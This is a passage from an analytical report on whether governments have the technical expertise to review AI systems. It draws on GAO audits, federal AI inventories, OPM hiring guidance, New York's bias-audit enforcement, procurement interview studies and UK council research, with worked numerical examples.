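The 90 completed entries at Veterans Affairs are also hard to interpret. All nine fields in each entry are filled in, but OMB sets no qualifications for the independent reviewer, so the same answer could mean that a statistician reran the tests or that a colleague read a summary. NASA's entry is in a way more informative. A spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, while the inventory recorded that nobody had completed the independent review.

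### How classification decides whether an expert looks

The minimum practices apply only to uses that an agency classifies as high-impact, so an agency can comply by reclassifying a use. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, and the EPA did it for a records management system.

These decisions may well be right, since an assistant that summarises meetings is not the main basis for any decision about someone's rights. The right classification for Copilot Studio is less clear, because staff use it to build AI agents and the risk depends on what they build. An agency that classifies the product once, as a tool, would need another way to notice if an office later built an agent that sorted applications.

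Few agencies have used a formal waiver. The Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned, and reported the waiver to OMB. But the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it did not need a waiver. The department may have been cautious, but the entry suggests that even the people who complete these inventories find the categories confusing.

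The number of high-impact uses varies greatly between departments. The Department of Health and Human Services put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the category, and had removed several it previously included, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. HealthLeaders reported that the department's data left questions about monitoring, appeals and feedback unanswered. Veterans Affairs has more software that affects individual patients because it runs hospitals, which explains some of the gap. The rest could come from how broadly each department interprets the definition.

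That definition turns on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and in August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, explained how it reads those words for hiring. OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact. But Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised agencies that four kinds of use are generally not:

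- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, which includes screening résumés and checking minimum qualifications
- checking that a file is complete before a job offer
- analysing hiring that has already finished

Kupor, who directs OPM, reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence, the official's judgement justifies the decision, not the AI's output. He applies this even to software that scores or ranks candidates, provided that an official reviews and certifies the results and other conditions are met. These are OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and each agency must still make its own determination.

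The Office of Personnel Management said that agencies had been too cautious about the high-impact standard and that hiring took 87 days on average. The government wants to reduce that average to 80 days.

Kupor writes in the memo that an agency must treat a use of AI as high-impact if officials nominally review the output but in practice approve it without checking the applicant's file. The output must identify the documents it relies on, and the agency must check its accuracy on a sample, paying particular attention to decisions that would eliminate an applicant. A recorded rationale that merely repeats the AI's is also not enough.

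Finding out what officials do with AI summaries is difficult. Suppose 400 people apply for a post and the AI summarises each application. An official who spends 15 minutes on every full file needs 100 hours, so the AI has saved little time. An official who spends two minutes on every summary needs about 13 hours, but then the AI's output has effectively decided most of the cases. The agency therefore saves much time mainly when the memo would make the use high-impact. References to the original documents may help an official check faster, but they may also lead the official to think checking is unnecessary, as citations apparently did for some physicians.

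An agency could test whether officials notice the AI's errors by having a second official decide a sample of cases without the AI, or by comparing how long officials spend on files. But once the agency has decided that the use is not high-impact, it can skip ongoing monitoring for harm and an independently reviewed impact assessment, among other things. The memo does ask agencies to check a sample for accuracy, but this only shows how often the AI is wrong and can't show whether an official would notice.

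Agencies must still verify that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly and that disabled applicants can use the process, and personnel rules still require them to validate their selection criteria against the duties of the job. But the written determination sent to the Chief AI Officer may be the only chance for someone with technical safety expertise to review the system, and that person would be relying on a description written by an office that wants to use it.

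In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clear instructions but found its guidance on evaluating applicants striking, because a tool can strongly influence an outcome without making the decision. He said several agencies had already used the same logic in their inventories. His objection seems right for software that ranks people. If a manager interviews only the top ten of 400 candidates, the ranking has determined the outcome for most of the other 390, even if the manager reads the ten files carefully.

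### What the registers leave out

Classification also depends on an agency knowing which AI it has. GAO's March audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows how hard this was for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in its first inventory in August 2022.

Much of that growth came from better counting. The IRS had started 42 of the 126 uses before June 2022, but many did not appear in the first list. Counting only uses still active in 2025, the number roughly tripled in three years, rather than growing twelvefold. One use, which looks for possible insider threats among the agency's own computer users, went unlisted for more than two and a half years after work on it began.

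GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the IRS's 126 inventory entries. More than a quarter of the 126 did not state what benefit the IRS expected, which a reviewer needs to know to weigh it against the risks. Nearly a tenth did not give the system's status or stage of development.

The IRS's inventory left out some AI. The agency uses a contractor, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. The officials responsible told GAO that they had not known the contractor was using AI. Without knowing that, they had no reason to ask for an independent review. The criminal investigation unit had not listed several tools that collect online information to build cases. An official said the agency had not examined thousands of contract documents that might reveal more uses of AI.

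The IRS built a model to help choose tax returns to audit for research, and two other units later used it to pick returns that looked risky. The IRS listed all three uses as one entry in the register because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency would consider the risks in each setting. GAO has the better argument, because a model that works on returns chosen for research may do worse on another group of taxpayers.

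Canada's government published the first version of its federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in it and recorded what information each entry gave about data, procedures, uncertainty and the role of staff. The users of 86% of the systems were government staff, and the usual purpose was efficiency.

The register's entries rarely describe how staff are trained, even for tools such as those used in medical adjudication and security screening, where users need to interpret an output and recognise a failure. Departments also say little about what staff should do when they disagree with the software, or how they make up for its limits.

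Descriptions of uncertainty vary widely. Many departments call their systems pilots or experiments, which gives readers some warning. Others emphasise accuracy and reliability, and some do not mention errors or limitations. One system uses computer vision to verify identity documents for people who need a social insurance number. According to Das and colleagues, its entry emphasises how well this works "when certain criteria are met" and plays down difficulties such as poor images and new kinds of fraud. About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

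None of this proves that the training does not exist. The fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's name, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and vendor, but none covers training, error rates or reviewers, so a department could fill in every field conscientiously and still leave these things out. The study is also interpretive. The first author did the initial coding, the other three helped refine it, and they did not measure how consistently different people would have coded the same entries. The main finding about training still seems safe, because it depends on whether the information is there rather than on a fine judgement about tone.

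For the same reason, the register reveals little about Canada's compulsory peer reviews. About 160 of the 409 systems were in production, but peer review is compulsory only for decisions about clients at impact level 2 or above. The fields that the study lists include neither the impact level nor the peer review. Finding out how many of the required reviews departments had published would mean matching the register by hand with the documents on the government's open data portal. The label "internal" isn't enough to exclude a system from that search. One internal tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Its users are civil servants, but its output may affect employers and migrants.

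Registers also depend on agencies reporting honestly and completely. City & State (2026) reported that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, had criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could reflect better reporting, more use of AI or both, as could the early growth at the IRS. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reported that a 2025 audit by the same office found state agencies were largely left to regulate their own use of AI. Government Technology noted that the audit covered four agencies and that some of their uses were consequential, such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications.

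### Who is left to do the reviews

Agencies need staff to keep an inventory accurate, and the IRS lost many of its AI staff in early 2025. Its research and analytics unit told GAO that 63 employees who worked on AI, full time or as part of their duties, left or went on long-term leave between January and May. That was about a tenth of the unit's staff, and most of the 63 had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The IRS later rehired some of the people it had dismissed, but moved many of them to other work.

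The IRS team responsible for AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. It then suspended its quality checks on the inventory, because checking an entry properly required meeting with the project team. In March 2025 the IRS also suspended its central reviews of AI uses, because federal guidance was changing rather than because of the staff cuts. A new policy in February 2026 restored independent review of high-impact uses by a group that includes tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers.

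GAO found that the IRS had not identified the AI skills it needed or planned how to get them. A hiring freeze stopped it from using its special authority to recruit data scientists quickly, and the government allowed agencies to hire only one person for every four who left. Officials said they would have to train existing staff instead. GAO concluded that training could close some of the gaps but not all, which fits the experimental evidence on short courses. A few days of training can teach a tax officer to question a risk score, but probably not to validate the model that produced it.

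Staff losses elsewhere in the agency also affected AI. The procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff in about two months, and around 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved some contracting. With fewer enforcement staff, the IRS will also carry out fewer audits, so it will have fewer results for retraining the models that select tax returns. Officials feared that the models would then select more taxpayers who owed nothing extra, though GAO did not measure whether such errors had increased. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

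A similar shortage appears at the Department of Defense, whose national security systems are exempt from OMB's minimum practices. The department has its own programme for safe and trustworthy AI, called Responsible AI. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the programme had problems with collaboration and staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office running the programme had filled only three of ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. At that time the department counted 378 uses of AI.

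The department had also moved the office down its hierarchy. From 2022 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer reported directly to the deputy secretary, an arrangement meant to produce an "empowered" officer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the change could sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it helped the office move much faster.

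Both claims could be true, since they concern different parts of the job. An office that sits with the engineers may well deliver software faster, but may also find it harder to tell them to stop. The move can't explain all of the programme's problems, though. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024, months before the reorganisation, and resumed in the same month as the move. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that, during the gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". These officials told GAO they had felt the council's absence, which is more than most evidence about advisory bodies can show.

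GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases the respondent said that no requirements for the system matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three the respondent did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases cannot represent all 378, and the respondents may have been the wrong people to ask. Still, their uncertainty is a bad sign, as it was when hospital IT chiefs answered "don't know" about testing. GAO had earlier recommended that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, which it must do before anyone can tell how large the shortage is.

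The federal government recruited AI experts, lost staff, and then began recruiting again. President Biden launched the first recruitment campaign in October 2023, as described in the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024). By April 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 AI experts and wanted 500 more by 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). Julie Siegel, a former senior official at OMB, told Time that recruiting AI specialists was hard because everybody else wanted them too.

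In 2025, more than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications staff left the government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). That December, the Trump administration started its own programme, Tech Force, to bring early-career workers into agencies for two years. By November 2026, about 500 engineers had started work, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

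That is one new engineer for every 39 people who left, although the two figures cover different kinds of job. Neither figure measures how many of these people could test a fraud score. An engineer in a first job may also find it hard to contradict a programme manager. A lack of candidates was apparently not the main obstacle. OPM counted 1,829 qualified technology candidates whom agencies could hire immediately, when only about 60 Tech Force recruits had started (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding.

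Some officials now plan for fewer human checks. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026, set conditions for letting AI agents work alone. According to Will, he would give them minimal privileges, and only in an agency with a good risk management framework, a careful analysis of its networks and continuous monitoring. These conditions would sensibly limit the damage that a hacked or malfunctioning agent could do. They would not reveal that an agent had wrongly refused a family's application, because a wrongful refusal looks like normal activity on a network. Rojas, a security lead, may have been thinking of IT work rather than benefits, and he was speaking at a conference, not announcing policy. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans involved.

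Training continues alongside these cuts. New US diplomats take a module on which AI tools they have and how they should and should not use them. Such a module may prevent some careless use, but it is not meant to train people to review a system.

### Two checks of the same 32 companies

The best evidence on the quality of a review comes from New York City, where auditors repeated a city department's work. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen applicants or evaluate staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

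The bias audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Judging the audit is harder than calculating the ratio, because someone has to find out whether the auditor was independent, whether the data came from suitable applicants, and whether the published summary covers everything it should.

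New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Their firm advises employers on such audits, so it may gain from stricter enforcement.

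| | City department | State auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Companies examined | 32 | The same 32 |
| Problems found | 1 | At least 17 potential violations |
| Use of the city's technology office | Not consulted about possible violations | Interviewed its staff about enforcement |

If all 17 are real and include the one the city found, the department detected about 6% of them. Breaking a publication rule is usually less serious than a software defect, but a 6% detection rate would be hard to defend in either case.

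The Comptroller blamed the result partly on the department's failure to use its formal workbook for investigations or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, whose technical staff were available. The city, like DOGE at Veterans Affairs, left expertise it already had out of the decision.

The difference between 1 and 17 can't measure the effect of expertise alone, because the auditors also came to look for failures, had time to do so, and may have read the law more strictly than the department. The 17 are only potential violations. The department told the auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to investigate all 17 fully. Neither side tested the hiring software itself, so the audit does not show whether any applicant suffered discrimination.

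The 32 companies may also look better than average, because researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union identified them by their published bias audits. An employer that published nothing would not be on the list, and it might not have been required to publish. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The city applies this only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. As with the "principal basis" question, the employer is usually the first to decide whether its software is covered.

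Complaints are unlikely to fill that gap. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The person who answered one call suggested complaining to the employer. The department has agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will consult the technology office, strengthen its reviews of bias audits, and use interviews and software demonstrations more often. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them, citing a lack of resources.

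Auditors could use the same method on the federal reviews. They could draw a sample from the 90 uses at Veterans Affairs, give each file to a qualified person who had not seen the first reviewer's comments, and count the serious problems the first reviewer missed. If the second reviewers found nothing new in ten files, auditors could be 95% confident only that no more than 22 of the 90 contained a missed problem. A clean sample of 30 would lower that limit to about seven. Each file might take an expert several days, so one person would need a few months to review 30. The second reviewers would also need access to the software and its test data, because if they read only the completed fields, they would probably miss the same things as the first reviewer.

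## Interviews with people who buy, sell and oversee AI

Most public bodies buy their AI, so a reviewer who wants to see the software or its test data usually has to ask a vendor. The contract determines whether the vendor must agree, and other staff negotiated it, often months earlier. Audits and inventories reveal little about how those staff chose the product and its terms, but interviews reveal more, including several ways an agency can buy AI without involving anyone who understands it.

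### What federal buyers lacked

For its April 2026 report on AI acquisitions, GAO examined 13 purchases in depth: four each at Homeland Security and Defense, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. They also spoke to officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce, about its work on AI across government.

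GAO's finding that all five agencies had limited access to technical experts is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds. GAO selected the problems that officials at most of the agencies had raised, then confirmed that each was an issue at all five. If it did this by asking officials at the remaining agencies directly, some may have agreed that they had a problem they would not have raised themselves.

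Because of the shortage, the Veterans Affairs team buying software for benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor. A criterion such as "demonstrated accuracy" would let a vendor cite the misleading 95% from the worked example. An expert might instead ask what share of flags would be correct at the office's base rate. GAO does not report whether the team chose a worse product as a result.

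At the disaster agency FEMA, the difficulty was time. FEMA bought a generative AI tool through an existing contract, without the right to require later tests. The tool was meant to help communities write hazard mitigation plans, which set out how to reduce damage from future disasters, and FEMA had retired it by February 2026. On its storm damage project, FEMA could not share the model's results with state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

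An expert could have warned FEMA's managers what they were giving up by going without the tests, and the managers could then have decided whether the tool was still worth having. More experts would not have given FEMA more time, though. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, so buyers have good reason to reuse an existing one.

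Vendors sometimes include AI that the buyer did not request. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, for example, the vendor included a chatbot. Such purchases have no criteria for the AI because the buyer did not set out to buy any.

### Teams, trial contracts and hidden test data

GAO describes two programmes that tried remedies like those in M-25-22, OMB's memorandum on buying AI. One is Maven, a military system that searches images for possible targets. Its early contracts lacked clear requirements, and officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They later formed teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers, and wrote performance requirements into the next contracts. They also used small contracts to test several vendors' products before committing to larger purchases.

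The other is USAi, a platform that offers chatbots to federal agencies. GSA officials said they were running a set of reliability tests on several products before awarding contracts longer than one year.

These steps are sensible, but GAO's account of them comes largely from the officials responsible and gives no figures on whether the software improved. A military programme can also call on more engineers than most benefit offices. Even Maven's officials wanted more training on data rights after two days of meetings with lawyers and contract staff.

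A small trial can also mislead a buyer who doesn't consider the base rate. Suppose a benefit office tests two fraud-scoring systems on 1,000 past claims, of which only ten (1%) are fraudulent. If one system catches 90% of frauds in the long run and the other 70%, and their misses are unrelated, the worse system will catch at least as many of the ten about 19% of the time. The office could make the comparison more reliable by adding known frauds from earlier years, but it would then have to use the real base rate to recalculate what share of each system's flags are correct.

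Keeping the test data from the vendor, as M-25-22 advises, stops the vendor from tuning its product to the test. But staff who know the service still have to choose cases that resemble the office's real work and decide the correct answers.

The contract has to secure the rights the buyer will need later. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose turning broad principles into clauses that a buyer can check. The contract for a case-handling system might require that staff can override every recommendation and that the software records both the recommendation and the final decision. It could also require the vendor to get the buyer's approval before updating the model, and require tests with representative users before the buyer accepts the product. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether such clauses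 lead to better systems.

Agencies could save effort by sharing such clauses. Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and Veterans Affairs had no policy that required staff to record what they learned, and all four agreed to introduce one. These records might keep the next buyer from leaving out the test clause that FEMA needed, though they would not replace a data scientist.

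### Purchases that go around the experts

City governments have similar problems and smaller budgets. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and read the cities' purchasing documents. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not build their own AI.

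In a full competition, staff from several departments score the proposals, and lawyers and IT specialists may take part. But governments acquire many AI systems without one. Employees can often use a city purchasing card for anything below a set price, sign up for a free service, or accept a donated system. They can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, usually without renegotiating its terms. An IT leader in one city said it was hard even to find out about cheap purchases until colleagues had made them.

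A procurement director explained that cities use price limits to direct attention to the riskiest purchases. That is reasonable for vehicles or building work, where a large contract can waste a lot of money, but it works badly for AI. A free transcription tool can expose residents' confidential information, and a cheap screening tool can wrongly reject hundreds of people.

Even a full review may miss the important questions. Johnson and colleagues found that IT reviewers commonly checked security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Those checks suit ordinary software, which reviewers assume does what its programmers intended, but they do not establish whether a prediction is valid or whether the training data resemble the city's population. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give residents false information. Vendors often left out basic facts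 unless the buyer asked, and employees in cities without AI standards were often unsure what to ask.

Three of the cities had created a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. One built the review into its existing online purchasing system so that staff would be likely to catch any AI that came through. In most of the other cities, IT staff got involved only once a formal competition had begun.

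The researchers found the cities through professional contacts and then asked participants to introduce colleagues. The sample leans towards large cities, so it probably understates the shortage of expertise in small ones. The interviews cannot show how often purchases avoid review, but they do identify routes around it that a city could close.

### What vendors disclose

Many governments now send vendors a standard list of questions. One of the most widely used in the United States is the "AI FactSheet" from the GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies that began with state and local governments. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, testing and governance. More than 300 public bodies have used it.

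In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed fact sheets and held about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers independently scored how much each fact sheet revealed, from one to three, and then settled their differences.

Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 fact sheets receiving the top score. They revealed much less about how they had built and tested it. On training data, 22 fact sheets received the lowest score and seven the highest. One vendor stated that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images showed. Another described its data as diverse, open-source and from the internet, which could apply to almost any product.

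Of the 39 fact sheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Without knowing the test cases, a benefit office cannot tell whether the product would be right about 90% of its own claims. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports. That may be true and useful, but it does not show whether the reports are correct.

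Some vendors treated the form as advertising, because the coalition publishes completed fact sheets in a searchable register where small companies have a chance to attract customers. Others worried that competitors could use public records laws to obtain their answers and learn the methods that gave them an advantage. Many vendors also build on another company's language model and do not know what data went into it. A stricter form could require vendors to disclose their own test results, but they could not provide information about the underlying model that they never had.

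Kuehnert and colleagues had AI specialists score the fact sheets because purchasing staff may lack the technical knowledge to judge the answers. If a specialist cannot tell what a 90% accuracy figure means, a purchasing officer is unlikely to do better. The study did not test whether purchasing staff could judge a complete answer, but interviewees on both sides said agencies might struggle to. The coalition's review mainly checks that vendors have answered the questions, so a public body cannot treat a published fact sheet as a sign of quality.

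One public employee did not want to know how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem. That is reasonable for a manager, provided that somebody tests whether the AI does solve it. A right to audit the product may not be enough to make this possible. *Fairness Theatre*, a 2026 paper on software that vendors control, draws on earlier research to argue that technical complexity and restricted access often make formal audit rights unusable. Buyers therefore need access to the product and someone able to use that access to test it.

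Buyers can still use the fact sheet to start a conversation. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". A purchasing officer might accept that answer, but someone with technical safety expertise would describe the agency's use and ask for results from a similar one. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend adding pilots, system tests or independent audits rather than relying on what vendors write. They took part in the coalition's meetings during the research, which gave them good access but may have made them more sympathetic to its aims. They scored vendors on how much they disclosed, not on whether it was true.

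### One approval for an agent that keeps acting

A fraud score gives one answer about each claim, while an agent may read the application, search a database, request a document, update the file and send a letter. Before launch, a reviewer can examine how the agent is supposed to do this, but never sees the thousands of actions it takes afterward.

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials in six agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. All had attended a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated. They described specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, whose staff had considerable authority and could veto projects. These units became involved in response to specific events, such as a new project, a new kind of data or a move from prototype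 to use. Their oversight largely ended after approval.

These specialists can stop a launch, which a Canadian peer reviewer cannot do. Interviewees often described their relations with project teams as adversarial, and some teams reduced a project's scope before consulting them. Reducing the scope may be good if it means dropping a risky feature, but it also suggests that teams feel less able to ask for advice early. Officials reported better results where governance specialists joined a project's steering team.

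An example with invented figures shows how errors can increase after an agency approves a system. Suppose an agent handles 200 applications a day and takes ten actions on each. If each action has a 0.1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, about 1% of applications contain an error, or two a day. The vendor then updates the language model, and the error rate rises to 0.5% per action. About 5% of applications then contain an error, or nearly ten a day. If nobody checks the system again for a year of 250 working days, nearly 2,000 more applications will contain errors than without the update, even though the agency's approval is still valid.

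Having a person approve every action would not work either. At one minute each, approving 2,000 actions a day would take more than 33 staff hours, and staff would soon stop reading them properly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also argues that effective oversight can cost enough to remove the benefit of using an agent.

A more practical approach is to separate actions by whether staff can undo them. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April 2026 paper, distinguishes checks after an action, intervention while the agent is working, and continuous monitoring of the whole system. Checking afterwards may be enough for a draft that stays in the file, but a payment or an email to someone outside the agency may already have done harm by then. The software could hold those actions for approval while the agent continues with tasks that don't depend on them. If each application in the example leads to one letter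 that staff must approve, spending a minute on each letter would take them a little over three hours a day. Checking the letters against the evidence would take longer.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that operational departments should take on more oversight, with some central coordination. This makes sense because a caseworker is more likely than a security specialist to recognise a wrong refusal. But their interviewees said that staff outside digital units had limited digital skills and heavy workloads. Giving those staff a screen full of agent activity without cutting their caseload would probably lead to more unchecked approvals.

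The interviews mainly concern how agencies supervise existing digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is partly a prediction. The sample is also very small, with only six people from one country. The newer papers support the prediction mostly with legal and technical arguments. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), for instance, calls for the capacity to monitor live systems and intervene in them, because existing static approaches are not enough for agents.

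*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Singapore's January 2026 framework as the only one dedicated to AI agents, although Canada's government and the Australian Signals Directorate have also published guidance on using them. The paper also cites a KPMG estimate that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Many buyers will therefore have to choose contract terms and monitoring arrangements before researchers have studied which ones work.

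### UK councils and the cost of specialists

Local councils deliver many of the most sensitive public services, such as social care, but have few specialists. For *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) interviewed 35 people between October 2025 and February 2026. They came from 22 organisations, including councils, central government and membership bodies. Fenning also reviewed 101 published examples of councils using AI.

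An interviewee in central London said public bodies there could not match the salaries at IBM, Google and Amazon. Another said a council usually has one or two people who know programming languages or AI technologies, while the rest of the team knows much less. In the Local Government Association's survey *State of the sector* (2025), which Fenning cites, 56% of respondents called a lack of staff capabilities a barrier to using AI, and 52% a lack of staff capacity. Only 13% cited a lack of support from senior leaders. Money was the most common barrier, at 62%.

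Organisations can get these skills without hiring, but the alternatives also take staff time. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners, policymakers and specialists between June and August 2025, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. Some interviewees suggested training sessions across several councils, and the researchers recommend hiring for demonstrated skills rather than formal qualifications. One participant cited a government review that found only 2% of local public sector staff had a background in digital, data or technology, compared with 6% across the public sector. When neighbouring councils recruit from the same small group, one council's hiring may worsen the others' shortages.

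One council officer told Fenning about salespeople who had no tested product but promised to prevent falls in social care in exchange for £200,000 a year and all the council's data. Another worried that suppliers would add AI to software the council already used, with no chance to opt out. A council that reviews only new purchases would miss these additions.

A little local expertise can prevent an unnecessary purchase. Warwickshire County Council tried an AI model on a project about access to food, and it was 63% accurate. A simpler data science method was 95% accurate, but someone had to know it existed and compare the two.

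Knowledge of the service also matters. One participant told Lyu and colleagues about a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and the social worker noticed only because she read it. No central team could have caught the error on the day, so if she hadn't read it, the person concerned might have received the wrong care plan.

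### Central experts and local staff

Fenning found general support for a central team that would help councils try new tools, then maintain the successful ones so that others could use them. One council has already released its document translation tool for others to use, and Somerset has shared the code for software that summarises education, health and care plans. The UK housing ministry's Local AI team held ethics sessions with councils in April 2026 and used what it heard to plan its next phase of work, according to MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026).

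The case for a central pool of experts rests mostly on the time it saves when councils buy the same products. Suppose ten experts, each working 220 days a year, serve 100 councils that each make five important AI purchases a year. The experts can spend 4.4 days on each purchase, which is enough to read documents and ask good questions, but hardly enough to validate a fraud score. But if the purchases involve only 50 products, the experts can spend 22 days testing each product and still have about two days to help with each purchase. They can also negotiate with a vendor on behalf of many customers, which should help with the poor contract terms and slow responses that councils describe.

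A central expert is also less dependent on the manager who wants the software. But the German interviews suggest that councils may avoid the central team, or tell it less, if they see it as an approval office that gets involved late and says no. A mistake by the central team would also affect every council that relied on its report.

Central tests cannot replace local ones. Different hospitals needed very different alert thresholds for the sepsis model to meet the same target. Two councils may have different base rates of fraud, record the same information differently, or use the same score for different decisions. Local staff know which records are unreliable and which families do not fit the usual categories. They also see the errors that appear after launch.

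The most convincing arrangement divides the work between central specialists and councils. The specialists would write contract clauses, question vendors, test common products and design a validation that councils can repeat. Each council would supply its own cases, set the threshold and monitor the results. Someone at the council needs protected time for this. One officer told Fenning that nobody was employed to handle the data protection and security steps for new research projects, so the officer did them around a normal job. If a council cannot spare anyone, the central team's advice will probably go unread, and the council would do better to postpone the purchase.

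Larger councils may be able to employ both kinds of expert. England is merging some smaller authorities, and Fenning suggests this could create councils with more specialists. Other councils might find this expertise at universities. A participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues said authorities working with universities were moving ahead faster, though these may be the authorities that already had the staff to manage a partnership.

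### How much weight the interviews can bear

US federal agencies, American cities, German officials and English councils all complain of missing expertise, so the complaint is hard to dismiss as one organisation's problem. But the studies are not fully independent. Three researchers worked on both the city purchasing study and the fact sheet study, and Lyu and colleagues cite Fenning's report.

Interviewees also have reasons to emphasise some problems over others. An IT manager who wants a larger team will readily mention a shortage of specialists but may be less willing to describe a warning they ignored. Vendors may prefer to blame a vague answer on competition rather than on poor test results. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than colleagues who decline.

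There is much less evidence on outcomes. Fenning found little robust data on what AI achieves for councils, and the 101 examples include press releases and vendors' accounts of their own products. Lyu and colleagues report that error rates, complaints and near misses rarely come up in councils' discussions of AI. None of the interview studies compares the error rates of systems that agencies bought with expert help with those of systems they bought without it.

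A central pool could make that comparison if more councils wanted help than it could serve. It could use a lottery to choose which councils to help among those buying similar systems, then test all the councils' systems, whether or not the pool had helped them, on cases that no vendor had seen. A year later, it could repeat the test and count how many serious errors each council had found by itself.

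## Company review offices and ethics boards

Large technology companies can afford specialists that most councils cannot. Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, more than a third of them full time, according to its May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI*. Some of them run a review that can change or stop a product. Most of what outsiders know about this review comes from Microsoft, which wants customers to trust its AI, so a case in which the company lost a sale is better evidence than a description of its values.

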